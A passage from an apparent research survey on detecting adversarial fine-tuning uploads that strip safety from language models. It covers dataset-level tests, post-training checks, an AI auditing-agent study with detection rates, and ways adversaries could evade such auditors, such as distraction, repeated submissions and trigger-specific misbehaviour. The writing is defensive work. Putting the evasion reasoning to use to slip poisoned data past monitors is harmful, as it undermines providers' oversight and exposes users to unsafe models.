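A dataset-level test can catch a pattern that no single example reveals. Suppose 1% of an upload lies three standard deviations from the reference mean in some direction. This moves the upload's mean by 0.03 standard deviations. With 10,000 examples, the mean would normally vary by about 0.01 by chance, so the shift stands out. With 1,000 examples, it would vary by about 0.03, so the shift would be hard to distinguish from chance.

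This calculation is optimistic, because legitimate uploads differ from the reference set by far more than chance alone would produce. A customer's medical questions would move the mean much further than 0.03 standard deviations. A test that passes such uploads would also pass uploads with a small share of harmful examples. A dataset-level test is therefore better for choosing which uploads to examine more closely than for accepting or rejecting them.

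### Checks after training

A provider can also test the fine-tuned model before releasing it. This measures the damage itself, so it can catch harm from data that passed every filter. However, a model may behave well on standard tests and misbehave only on prompts of a particular form. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases from their study of GradShield, which relies on a safety test after training.

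Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a language model to investigate each fine-tuning job. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run the HEx-PHI requests, adapt those requests to patterns in the data, and write code. It gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of five benign jobs and eight adversarial ones, including identity-shifting data and insecure code. Basic content moderation of the datasets did not detect the adversarial jobs.

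The table gives the share of adversarial audits in which the auditor detected the attack. The last row is for a lead auditor that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HEx-PHI test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
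| Data, both models and adapted HEx-PHI test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |
| Lead auditor, data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 0.843 |

The main result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate. There were only 100 benign audits, so 1% is one false alarm, and allowing it raised detection with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%. The lead auditor's 49.4% detection with no false alarms is arguably more impressive, but it is also based on only five benign jobs.

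The standard safety test did poorly alone, but the adapted version helped a great deal because the auditor could use the training data to decide what to ask the model. With a summary of the whole dataset, the auditor could also find adversarial examples that made up only 1% of an upload. A distance score might similarly help by pointing the auditor to unusual examples, since the basic viewing tool shows one example at a time and a typical audit lasts about 20 turns.

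Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The benign jobs used datasets such as Alpaca, which can weaken refusals, and one in Kashmiri, after which the model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues say that the auditor still has difficulty with subtle, unintended erosion.

They also tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated adversary might succeed. Even without distracting the auditor, an adversary could often get past it by trying repeatedly. At a 56.2% detection rate, at least one of three adversarial uploads would pass 82% of the time, if audits were independent and the provider didn't close the account after the first detection.

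### The combination nobody has tested

No published study appears to have tested a distance filter on fine-tuning data against an adaptive adversary and then measured the model's refusals, though several come close.

| Study | Adversary adapts to the defence | Distance filter on training data | Harmful answers measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, classification error |
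| Borji | Yes | No, filter on test images | No |
| SOT (Wang, Li and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | No | No, gradient filter | Yes |
| *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) | Yes | No, altered training method | Yes |

The safety-aware probing study shows that harm can be measured under an informed attack. With its altered training method, the model's harmfulness score began below 24 and reached only 27.6 after ten epochs of attack, while ordinary fine-tuning led to a score of about 60 by the fifth epoch. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a language-model experiment in which an adversary works against a Mahalanobis detector. But that adversary controls the training process, and the detector screens inputs to the finished model rather than fine-tuning data.

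SOT would be a good choice for the missing test because it already filters uploads by distance and has results on fixed data for comparison. A provider could have a separate team prepare uploads with full knowledge of the filter, then train a model on the uploads that pass. It could publish the attack success rate for each budget and false positive rate without releasing the data.
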